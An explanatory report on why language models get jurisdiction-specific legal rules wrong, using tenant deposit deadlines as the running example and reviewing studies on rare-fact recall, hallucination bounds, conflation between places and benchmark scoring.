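# Why Language Models Get Local Rules Wrong, and How Oversight Should Weigh the Errors

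## What a local rule is and how a model can get it wrong

A local rule is one that varies by jurisdiction, meaning the territory or legal system a person lives under, so a question about it has several right answers. A common example is how long a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit after the tenant moves out. The limit in California is 21 days, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. In New York, section 7-108 of the General Obligations Law sets the limit at 14 days, and a landlord who misses the deadline loses the right to keep any of the money (New York State Senate, *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*). Voter registration deadlines and conditions for unemployment pay are also local rules.

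Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions like this every day, and some of their answers are wrong. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it does not match the facts. For a local rule, the facts are the law in force in that place.

About half of US adults now use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) summarises a later survey of 5,273 adults, in which only 8% said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots to learn about that year's elections. Of these, 40% wanted information on registration, polling locations or voting by mail, where the answer usually depends on the state or county. That is about 3% of all adults, or several million people. The 40% figure is based on only 427 respondents and has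 a margin of error of 5.7 points.

The share is higher for legal problems. The British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Among those with a dispute, the figure was 26% for people aged 18 to 24 and 10% for people aged 55 to 64. The participants came from Prolific, an online survey panel, so they may be more comfortable with chatbots than the general public.

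One chatbot user quoted in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) wrote, "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit", and asked what to do. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, which gives the others some chance of noticing a mistake. But often no lawyer will be there to notice it. The Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, puts the share of adults there who face a legal problem without any professional support at around 32%.

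### Layers of law, and dates

Finding out whether a limit is 14 or 21 days can take several steps. In a federal country such as the United States, the national legislature makes some rules, the states make others, and cities add their own. Each level also has different kinds of law. A legislature passes a statute, an agency may fill in the details by regulation, and courts decide what the words mean in a particular dispute.

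The answer to the deposit question depends on several of these layers. California's deadline is in a state statute, and the Berkeley Rent Board, a city body, refers tenants to that statute but offers its own calculator for the interest on deposits. In New York, an appeals court ruled in *Cohen v Abruzzo* in June 2024 that a landlord who wants to pay for a tenant's damage out of the deposit must comply with the section requiring an itemised statement within 14 days (New York Appellate Digest, 2024). A tenant who damaged the flat can therefore be entitled to the deposit back if the landlord's statement came late.

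A city's law can also decide which state rule applies. Section 7-108 excludes rent-stabilized flats, whose rents may rise only within set limits. Section 7-107 covers these flats if they fall under either New York City's rent stabilization law of 1969 or a state act of 1974. A tenant in New York City may need to know whether the flat is rent-stabilized before looking up the deadline.

The answer also depends on the date. Until late 2025, section 7-107 had no 14-day limit and covered only who owes the tenant the deposit after the building changes hands, as the struck-out text in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S952B* (2025) shows. That bill rewrote the section, and the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2025) dates the change to 15 November 2025. The current version, the New York State Senate's *Deposits made by tenants of rent stabilized dwelling units*, has the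 same 14-day limit and forfeiture as section 7-108. A rent-stabilized tenant who asked in October 2025 and again in December should have received two different answers. Someone asking today about a tenancy that ended in the summer of 2025 may still need the older answer.

Some rules in California's statute depend on dates. Section 1950.5 of the Civil Code, whose October 2025 text is in GovBuddy's *AB 414*, generally caps a deposit at one month's rent, but the cap does not apply to deposits collected before 1 July 2024. The landlord must photograph the flat at the start of a tenancy only if the tenancy begins on or after 1 July 2025. Two neighbours in one building can therefore have different rights. Anyone who tests a model on such questions needs an answer key (the set of answers that the test treats as correct) that specifies the place, the date and sometimes the type of home.

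### Where a model's answer comes from

A model acquires most of its facts in pretraining, when the developer runs a very large body of text through it and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. It learns California's deadline from many sentences about California landlords and 21 days, rather than from a fact someone entered. After enough of these sentences, "21" becomes the most likely next word when the words before it concern a California deposit. Sentences about New York are almost identical except for the number, and the name of the state may be several paragraphs away or missing from the page. The training text also ends at some date, so it lacks later changes to the law. For laws that changed shortly before that date, pages with the old version will usually outnumber pages with the new one.

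In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing a text. This stage affects the tone and length of the model's answers, which requests it refuses, and how readily it warns the user to see a lawyer. It adds comparatively little knowledge of deposit law, but it strongly affects how much of that knowledge the user sees. The model may give a number on weak grounds if raters prefer direct answers, or withhold a number it would have got right if they reward caution.

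In retrieval, the system searches the web or a database for pages relevant to the user's question, and the model uses them to write its answer. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Retrieval can supply a law that is newer than the training text, but it can also supply an inaccurate page. GetDepositBack's *New York Tenant Rights*, a page on an anonymous website, states that landlords have 14 days to return a deposit in New York City and 30 days in the rest of the state. The statute makes no such distinction. Official sites can also be out of date. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's online copy of California's deposit statute predates the current numbering.

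### Five kinds of wrong answer

**An invented rule** has no basis in any law. The split between New York City and the rest of the state is an example, whether a model makes it up or copies it from a page. A model is likely to invent a rule when its training text has little on the subject and it fills the gap with something that sounds like a statute. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) found wholly non-existent laws in only 0.5% of the answers it examined. Most of the errors it found were attached to a real statute, so a checker has to read the statute as well as confirm that it exists.

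**Another place's rule** is a real rule that the model gives for the wrong jurisdiction, an error called conflation. A New York tenant who is told "21 days" will wait a week longer than necessary, without knowing that the landlord has already forfeited the money. A Californian who is told "14 days" may accuse a landlord who still has a week left. A model can confuse the two rules because their wording in the training text is nearly identical. The error can also come from an assumed jurisdiction, the place whose rules a model applies when the user has not named one. In that case the model may have California's law right, and the remedy is to ask where the user lives.

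**An outdated rule** was once correct. A model trained on text from early 2025 might tell a rent-stabilized tenant in New York that the 14-day limit does not cover the flat, which was true until November of that year. Citations can become outdated too. When Curran and colleagues asked a model the deposit question for Los Angeles, it gave the right 21 days but cited subdivision (g)(1) of the statute. They marked this as a minor error because the deadline is in (h)(1). The deadline used to be in (g)(1), as the copy from Santa Clara shows. Subdivision (g) now contains the duties to photograph the flat, the earliest of which began in April 2025. The test took place in late 2024, so the citation may have been correct then. Newer documents fix this kind of error, provided that both the documents and the answer key have dates.

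**A disputed rule stated as settled** is harder to mark, because the answer key itself is uncertain. New York's rent-controlled flats are a smaller group than its rent-stabilized ones and fall under older laws. The lawyer Eileen O'Toole (2025), in *Security Deposit Return Requirements Expanded to Cover Rent-Regulated Tenants*, wrote that the 14-day rule now protects rent-controlled tenants as well. The wording of the statutes supports the opposite reading. Section 7-108 excludes flats under the rent control laws from its 14-day rule, and the new section 7-107 covers only flats under the two rent stabilization laws. Perhaps a court will side with O'Toole. Until then, a model that tells a rent-controlled tenant only "14 days" or only "no limit" leaves out something the tenant needs. A good answer would mention the disagreement and the reason for it.

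**An answer too vague to act on** will pass a fact-check because it contains nothing false. "Deadlines for returning deposits vary by state, so check your local law" is true everywhere but doesn't help a tenant who has been waiting for 30 days. Models hedge this way more often because of post-training than because they lack the knowledge. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports a 0% rate of factual errors from ChatGPT and Google AI in the final round of its tests on voter questions, but many answers were incomplete.

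### Counting the errors

A single error rate combines these kinds of error. Suppose two models each answer 100 deposit questions and each get 20 wrong. If the first model's errors are all outdated rules, giving it current statutes may fix nearly all of them. If the second model's errors all come from assuming California when the user named no state, the same statutes will help little, because the model will look up the wrong state's law.

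Counting false and vague answers separately also shows when a developer has traded one kind of error for the other. Suppose a model gives tenants 80 correct answers and 20 false ones. After further training for caution, it gives 55 correct answers, 5 false ones and 40 vague ones. False answers have fallen by three quarters, but the number of tenants who got a usable answer has also fallen, from 80 to 55. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with a vague one, and a developer who doesn't count vague answers can't see that tradeoff.

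Kuzma, in *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI*, makes a related objection to scoring only the final answer. Many different legal arguments lead to the same conclusion, so a mark for the conclusion cannot show whether the argument behind it is outdated, unresolved or already defeated. For example, a model that told every New York tenant "14 days" was wrong about rent-stabilized flats in October 2025. New York's change of law made that answer right by December, so the model's score went up although nobody had improved the model.

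Some tests ask for a list instead of a single answer, and there the usual measures are precision, recall and the F1 score. Imagine asking a model which of the 50 US states have a certain provision in their deposit law. Twenty states have it. The model names 25, of which 15 are right. Precision is the share of named states that are right, 15/25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of right states that the model found, 15/20 or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

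F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The formula keeps the result close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that named all 50 states would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.40, and its F1 score would be 0.57, compared with a plain average of 0.70. Plain accuracy can mislead when a model names too few states. A model that named none would be right about the 30 states without the provision, for an accuracy of 60%, but its F1 score would be 0.

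Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 90 are correct, it is well calibrated on those answers. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A well-calibrated model can still often be wrong, as long as its stated confidence is correspondingly low. This makes calibration useful for abstention, which means declining to answer when confidence is too low.

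An average can hide a problem here too. A model might state 90% confidence in 100 answers about California and 100 about Wyoming, and get 98 of the California answers and 82 of the Wyoming answers right. It would look perfectly calibrated overall because 90% of its answers were right. But a tenant in Wyoming, which has a small population and less text about its local law, would be trusting it too much.

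## Rules that are rarely written about are learned less well

A gap like the one between California and Wyoming can arise in pretraining, because how well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how many documents state it. A single web page about deposits in Wyoming makes the model only slightly more likely to predict that state's deadline, and the next million pages change the same parameters again. Pages about other states make the model more likely to predict 14 or 21 days instead. Further pages about Wyoming restore the right number and teach the model to give it for more wordings of the question, but if there are only one or two, the model may still predict a more common number.

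Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this effect on trivia questions. For each question, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, any document that names both Dante and Florence counts as relevant. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

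Questions with few relevant documents might simply be harder, so the researchers ran two checks. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but there was little difference on those that had few, because the first model had mostly failed them too. This is good evidence that training on more relevant documents makes models more accurate, at least for trivia and models of that size.

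Collecting more web text may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections of training text and found that ordering the questions by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same result in each, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others, and there is no obvious reason a small state's deposit law would be an exception.

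*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) found the same relation in nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining text is public. The versions with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answer appeared in more than 50 documents as on questions whose answer appeared in one to five. The smallest version, with 561 million parameters, answered almost no questions correctly, however often the answer appeared.

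### What larger models have changed

Models have grown a great deal since BLOOM. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 of them for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a stand-in for the amount of training text about it. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

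quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, c is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The two coefficients give a rate of exchange. Ten times as much writing on a topic improves recall about as much as doubling the size of the model. If the same rate held for law, and a state had a hundredth of California's text, a model would have to be about four times larger to know that state's law as well as the smaller model knows California's. That is a big "if", because the formula explains only 60% of the variation even for references.

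DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Yet across all 24 topics its scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency (0.02), because it did well on nearly all of them. Size seems to have evened out the scores for most topics but left a steep drop for the rarest.

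Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions sorted into seven tiers of obscurity. Even the best models got only about 22–28% right on the most obscure tier, and Li attributes some of that to lucky guesses. Among open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. In a comparison of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models were not measurably better than older ones of the same size. Small models became much better at reasoning over that period, but apparently not at storing rare facts. A free chatbot may therefore give a tenant worse answers about a little-discussed rule if the provider runs it on a smaller model. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of earlier work, likewise concludes that scaling has raised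 average performance while failures on rare and specialised knowledge persist.

Those failures may have a different cause in the largest models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date and let it continue, or asked for the missing item straight after the passage. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. But of the facts it had stored, it could answer questions about 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. When the model reasoned at length before answering, that gap shrank from about 21 points to 12.5.

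So a frontier model that fails on a rare fact has often stored it but cannot recall it. This revises the explanation given by Kandpal and colleagues, who treated such failures as facts the model had not learned. The finding may not fully apply to local rules, because developers are likely to make sure to include Wikipedia in their training text, while a city's rent ordinance may exist only on the city's own website. Still, anyone testing a model on Wyoming's deadline should let it reason first, since a quick wrong answer doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the number.

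### A lower bound on errors

Models that lack a fact often give a wrong answer instead of saying they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to some of these errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. The proof is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from a pattern.

The argument starts from the facts that appear exactly once in training. Their share of all the training examples is a good estimate of how often a new question, drawn from the same mix, will be about a fact that never appeared at all. (The estimate goes back to Alan Turing.) For a birthday that never appeared, the model has 365 dates to choose from and no reason to prefer one. Pretraining teaches it to imitate the text, and the text usually gives a date where a date belongs. So the model gives one too, and it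 is nearly always wrong. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after pretraining.

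Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so s is 0.20. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so 2/m is about 0.005, and the third term is about 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it will give a wrong date for at least 18% of questions, which is close to the 20% share of facts seen once. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier form of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it didn't cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

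Deposit deadlines differ from birthdays because few values are plausible. Suppose there are only five: 14, 21, 30, 45 and 60 days. Then m is 4 and 2/m is 0.5, which makes the right-hand side negative, so the bound guarantees no minimum error rate. The theorem also shows that if every question has the same number of wrong answers, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most s − s/(m + 1), ignoring a term that is tiny here. That limit is still about 20% for birthdays, but it is 16% for the deadlines because a blind guess among five values is right one time in five.

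Guessing works even better if one deadline is more common than the others. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that every answer is equally likely. *Innovation* (2026) describes a looser version of the assumption behind the earlier bound, in which an unseen statement may be more likely to be true than the average one, up to a fixed factor. This is closer to how legislatures set deadlines, since they are more likely to choose 30 days than 17.

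This makes testing harder, because a model that has learned nothing about a state can answer a question about its deadline correctly by giving the most common deadline in the country. Section numbers are much harder to guess. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked three models to name the article that contains a particular rule. They were right 94–100% of the time for the GDPR, the European Union's much-discussed data protection law, and 6.5–40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's data protection law. On the Saudi law, 60–77% of the answers cited a wrong, nonexistent or repealed article.

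The bound applies to a model that has only been pretrained. A developer can later train the model to admit ignorance, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing.

### Federal case law in 2024

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models know some parts of one country's law better than others. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked four models questions such as who wrote the opinion and whether the court upheld the decision below. On questions with a checkable answer, error rates ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. All four models are now outdated and current ones would presumably do much better, so the differences between courts are now more interesting than the rates themselves.

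The models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court, more about the appeals courts and the most about the district courts, where most federal cases begin. Part of this difference comes from the questions, one of which supplied a case's citation and asked which court had decided it. The citation identifies the court if it was the Supreme Court, but otherwise leaves 13 possible appeals courts or 94 possible district courts.

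Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids that problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by prominence, using the network of citations between them. The models made errors less often on more prominent cases, and for three of the four models the error rate fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. The models also did worse on the oldest and newest cases than on those from the later twentieth century.

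The explanation fits the appeals courts less well. Most of these courts cover a group of states called a circuit. Errors were lowest in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and in the Second, Third and First, which include New York, Pennsylvania and Maine respectively. Errors tended to be high in the middle of the country, but they were highest for the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Perhaps lawyers' regard for a court is a poor guide to how much the web contains about its cases, but nobody can tell without a count of the documents.

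### One hundred problems in three cities

Most people with a legal problem need a statute rather than the history of a federal case. Curran and colleagues tested models on questions of this kind, and the Los Angeles deposit answer described earlier came from their study. They took 100 problems that people had posted on Reddit's r/legaladvice forum, 25 each on housing, employment and family matters and 25 on crime and traffic. They rewrote each problem as a sentence or two plus a question, removing anything that revealed the location. Then they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each one for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and to cite and summarise a supporting law.

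That produced 900 answers. Two qualified lawyers looked up the cited laws and compared them with the models' summaries. An error was minor if the summary was right in most essential respects, and major otherwise. Both lawyers marked 201 of the answers, and their agreement on these was substantial (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The table gives the share of answers with either kind of error, except in the last row.

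| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| All subjects | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major errors only | 24% | 37% | 46% |

The differences between the cities are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). They are also larger than the differences between the three models, whose overall rates ranged from 52% to 56%. The gap between cities is wider for major errors, which were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles.

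The error rates are a little low because the formula counts replies saying that no written law applied as free of error. There were 86 such replies, 75 of them from Gemini. Without them, the error rates would be about 50% for Los Angeles, 61% for London and 68% for Sydney.

Of the 33 Sydney answers that cited Australia's national Fair Work Act, 39% had an error. All 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in the state of New South Wales, had an error. Curran and colleagues take this as a sign that models are less accurate on the law of smaller jurisdictions, and suggest that pretraining data contains less text about it.

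Housing was the hardest subject in every city, so tenancy law may just be difficult. Comparing cities in the table gives a rough correction for that. Sydney's error rate was 24 points higher than that of Los Angeles on housing but 1 point lower on employment. The models therefore had particular trouble with Sydney's housing law, and a plausible reason is that it is state law. But each figure in the subject rows comes from 75 answers, given by three models to the same 25 problems, and nearly half of Sydney's housing answers cited a single act. Some peculiarity of that act could have produced much of the difference.

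### Agreement across repeated answers

Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and graded only the most common answer, matched word for word. The repetition also let them measure the model's consistency. Answers that recurred more often were less likely to be wrong. The rank correlation between consistency and error rate was −0.89, and −0.94 for major errors, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell with every increase in consistency. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o alone, at about −0.6.

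Rare training text would produce this pattern. When a model has learned a fact only weakly, several answers have almost the same probability, and a small disturbance can change which one it gives. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

A chatbot provider could use this as a warning sign without an answer key, by asking its model the same question several times in the background and telling the user when the answers disagree. This takes several times the computation. Matching answers word for word is also too strict, since "21 days" and "three weeks" would count as a disagreement. A more serious weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If its training data contained California's rule far more often than New York's, it may answer a New Yorker's question with "21 days"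 every time.

### Is the amount of text really the cause?

Both legal studies used proxies for the number of training documents, because the models' developers don't publish their data. Curran and colleagues point to population, which is 39 million in California and 8 million in New South Wales. London doesn't fit this pattern, because the error rate was higher for London than for Los Angeles even though England and Wales have about 60 million people.

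The organisation of the law is another possible cause. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, so a model has fewer names to choose from. The answers for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. The four most-cited laws made up 57% of the citations for Los Angeles, 39% for Sydney and 25% for London. If this explained the errors, London should have had the most, but Sydney did. The effect of codes is also hard to separate from the effect of rarity, because a law that covers more subjects will be named in more documents.

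The scenarios may favour Los Angeles. They came from a largely American forum, and removing place names doesn't change which problems Americans have or how they think about them. A question that California's statute answers in one sentence may have no direct counterpart in English law. This can't be the whole explanation, because the employment problems came from the same forum and the results for Sydney were as good as those for Los Angeles. But it could account for part of the gap in the other subjects.

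Researchers could separate these explanations with tests that change one thing at a time:

- **Count the documents.** With a model whose training text is public, researchers could ask the same deposit question for all 50 US states and count the documents that give each state's rule. The questions would all be about one country and one subject. A benchmark such as LaborBench, which *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) built on state labour law, could supply more questions. If rarity is the cause, accuracy should follow the count even among states that organise their law in the same way.
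- **Stay within one code.** California's Civil Code has sections that thousands of websites explain and others that hardly anyone mentions. If models do equally well on both, the code's structure matters more than the amount of text.
- **Change the source of the problems.** Researchers could collect problems from British and Australian forums and ask about all three cities again. If Los Angeles loses its lead, the American questions were responsible for it.
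- **Retrain.** The strongest test would copy the experiment of Kandpal and colleagues by training a model with and without the documents on one state's tenancy law. Adding documents about a neglected state would test the same thing in the other direction, and would show how many pages it takes to make a difference.

Language needs a separate test, because a law with little commentary in English may have plenty in its country's own language. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* has a suitable design, with questions about both the GDPR and the Saudi law in each of two languages. If a model does badly on the Saudi law in both languages, the language of the question is not the main problem. But the study covers only two laws, which differ in many ways besides how much is written about them. A stronger version would include several laws that are widely discussed in one language and hardly at all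 in the other.

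## Giving one place's rule as another's

A model may have learned New York's 14-day limit and still tell a New York tenant "21 days". This error, called conflation, has a different cause from errors due to rare training text. The model has learned a real rule, and perhaps both, but hasn't associated the rule strongly enough with its place. Training on more pages about New York may therefore help less than making the answer depend more on the words "New York" in the question.

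Deposit laws are worded so similarly across states that a model in pretraining can predict nearly all of a sentence about a deadline without using the state's name. If most of its examples come from one state, that state's deadline is usually a good prediction too.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this effect experimentally in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They use the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases in which a fact that is common in the training text crowds out a similar but rarer one. In one example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named the country's leader, Kim Jong Un.

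The overshadowing account divides a statement into the words that two facts share, the words that distinguish them, and the answer. For the deadline to return a deposit, the shared words concern landlords and tenants, the distinguishing words are "California" or "New York", and the answers are 21 and 14 days. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers the New York question as if the state's name were missing.

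The relative hallucination rate, R, measures this error as the ratio of two rates. Suppose a model answers "21 days" to 90% of questions about California and to 45% of questions about New York. R is then 45/90, or 0.5. If the model never answered "21 days" for New York, R would be 0.

Web text words the same fact in too many ways for anyone to count every mention, so Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random word fragments. The training data contained no false statements that could explain the errors. The common fact had between 2 and 100 examples for each example of the rare one, and the results followed the formula

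R = α log(P / P_c)

where P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P_c are constants. Whenever P grows by the same factor, R rises by the same amount. If R were 0.2 at a ratio of 4 and 0.4 at a ratio of 16, it would be 0.6 at 64. The line can't continue forever, because a model can't give the wrong answer more than 100% of the time.

If this holds for law, the ratio of pages about New York to pages about California matters more than the number of pages about New York. Ten times as many pages about both states would leave P unchanged. The trivia results of Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the extra pages would still help, so both the ratio and the number may matter.

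The same kind of formula fitted the effect of question length. Zhang and colleagues divide the length of the whole prompt by the length of the distinguishing words. The ratio is about 10 if a tenant asks a ten-word question that includes "Wyoming", and about 100 if the tenant tells the whole story in 100 words and names the state once. The formula predicts more conflation at the higher ratio. The researchers saw something similar in GPT-4o with Schrödinger's cat, a physics thought experiment in which the cat usually has a 50% chance of being alive. The model answered 0% when a short question said that the cat was already dead, but 50% when a longer question described the box in more detail and still said that the cat was dead.

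R also rose as models grew from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. This trend probably doesn't carry over to current chatbots. Smith and colleagues found that larger models recalled scholarly references better, and Li found the same for obscure facts. But neither study paired each rare fact with a common rival, so larger models might still do worse when a rare fact has one.

Zhang and colleagues then used the lines from the artificial data to predict error rates in models they had trained further on ordinary sentences. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual rate. In one task, five invented events took place in Dubai for every one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event. This resembles conflation, except that the place was the answer here, while in a question about a local rule it is part of the question.

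They also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. A program hides a word of the question, checks what the model would answer without it, and lowers the probability of those answers. If the program hid the state's name in a deposit question, the model would presumably give the most common deadline, and the program would then make that answer less likely. This method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on questions about the dates of events from 41% to 65%. The model must have stored some of the right answers already, as the idea of overshadowing implies.

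### The same facts in three legal systems

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested in *CROSSLEX* whether current models can distinguish the laws of China, California and Germany. For each of 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, they wrote seven sets of facts, 385 in total, without naming a country. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need the consent or later approval of the minor's legal representative.

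A language model turned the facts into 6,149 questions, and two legally trained reviewers checked each one. In some questions, the tested model must give the conclusion for a single named place. In combination questions, it must choose the option that has the right conclusion for all three places. In matching questions, it must assign each place a conclusion from a pool. The table gives accuracy in percent on the one-fifth of questions that Yang and colleagues kept for testing. The last three columns break the matching questions down by place.

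| | Single place | Combination | Matching, all three right | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |

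There are good reasons to doubt Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the models know the law of each place but often can't match what they conclude to the right legal system. If the conclusion were right, GPT-5.6 would conflate legal systems in more than half of its answers whenever it has to handle three at once.

### Why the matching scores are doubtful

Yang and colleagues kept a question in the test only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited suitable laws. This removed most questions that models of that generation find hard, so scores near 100% on the single-place questions are weak evidence of how well models know the law in general.

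The filter also covered the matching questions, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them correctly, apart from any that the reviewers later revised. But their successors, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got fewer than half of them right. Both companies' models are unlikely to have lost this ability in one update.

The scores for each place are also odd, because they average 48% but would average about 62% if all of GPT-5.6's failures were swaps, such as giving California's conclusion for Germany and Germany's for California. China would still be right in that case, so GPT-5.6 would get one place out of three right on each failed question. The average would then be 43.7% plus a third of the 56.3% of questions it failed.

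This argument works only if all four matching scores are based on the same questions. They probably are, because every matching percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 536. The caption of a chart in the paper mentions "multiple denominators" without explaining them, but that chart is about the five areas of law. If the questions are the same, GPT-5.6 failed 302 of them and made only 75 correct matches in those 302, so at least 227, or three quarters, had nothing right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure is at least 257 out of 319.

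A model that knew the three conclusions but assigned them to places at random would do better than that. Of the five wrong ways to assign them, three swap two conclusions and leave one place right, and two leave no place right, so about 40% of the model's failures would get all three places wrong. Wrong conclusions in the pool could raise that share, but the combination questions also had wrong options, including some with swapped rules, and GPT-5.6 avoided them 98% of the time.

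Llama-3.3-70B, a much older model, failed partially. It got all three places right less often than GPT-5.6, but it averaged 62% across places and scored 31 points higher than GPT-5.6 on California. GPT-5.6 had scored 100% on single-place questions about California, so a lack of knowledge about the state can't explain the difference.

Perhaps many of the responses from GPT-5.6 and Gemini were blank, cut off, or in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The citation scores fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues compute an F1 score between the laws a model cites and those in the answer key, whether or not the answer is right. From the combination questions to the matching questions, this score fell from 39 to 19 for GPT-5.6 and from 50 to 24 for Gemini, but stayed at about 52 for Claude. If the responses that got nothing right had contained no citations and the rest had cited as well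 as before, the scores would have fallen to about 23 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini. The paper doesn't report how many responses were unreadable, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the scores better than mass confusion between legal systems does.

Claude's results are more useful for estimating conflation. It failed 70 matching questions but matched 117 places correctly in them, so it must have matched two places correctly in at least 47 of the 70. Those 47 failures can't be swaps, because a swap leaves two places wrong. In them, Claude either gave one place's conclusion to two places, which would be conflation, or chose a conclusion that was wrong for every place. If every failure were conflation, conflation would affect 13% of the matching questions.

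Qwen3.7-Max correctly answered all the single-place questions about China and 93.5% of those about Germany. On the matching questions, it did better on Germany, with 94.4% correct compared with 79.5% for China. A model that had simply learned less about one country would do worse on that country on both kinds of question. Some of Qwen's errors may therefore come from confusing one place's rules with another's, although the wrong options for China could also have been harder to reject.

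### Retrieval and further training

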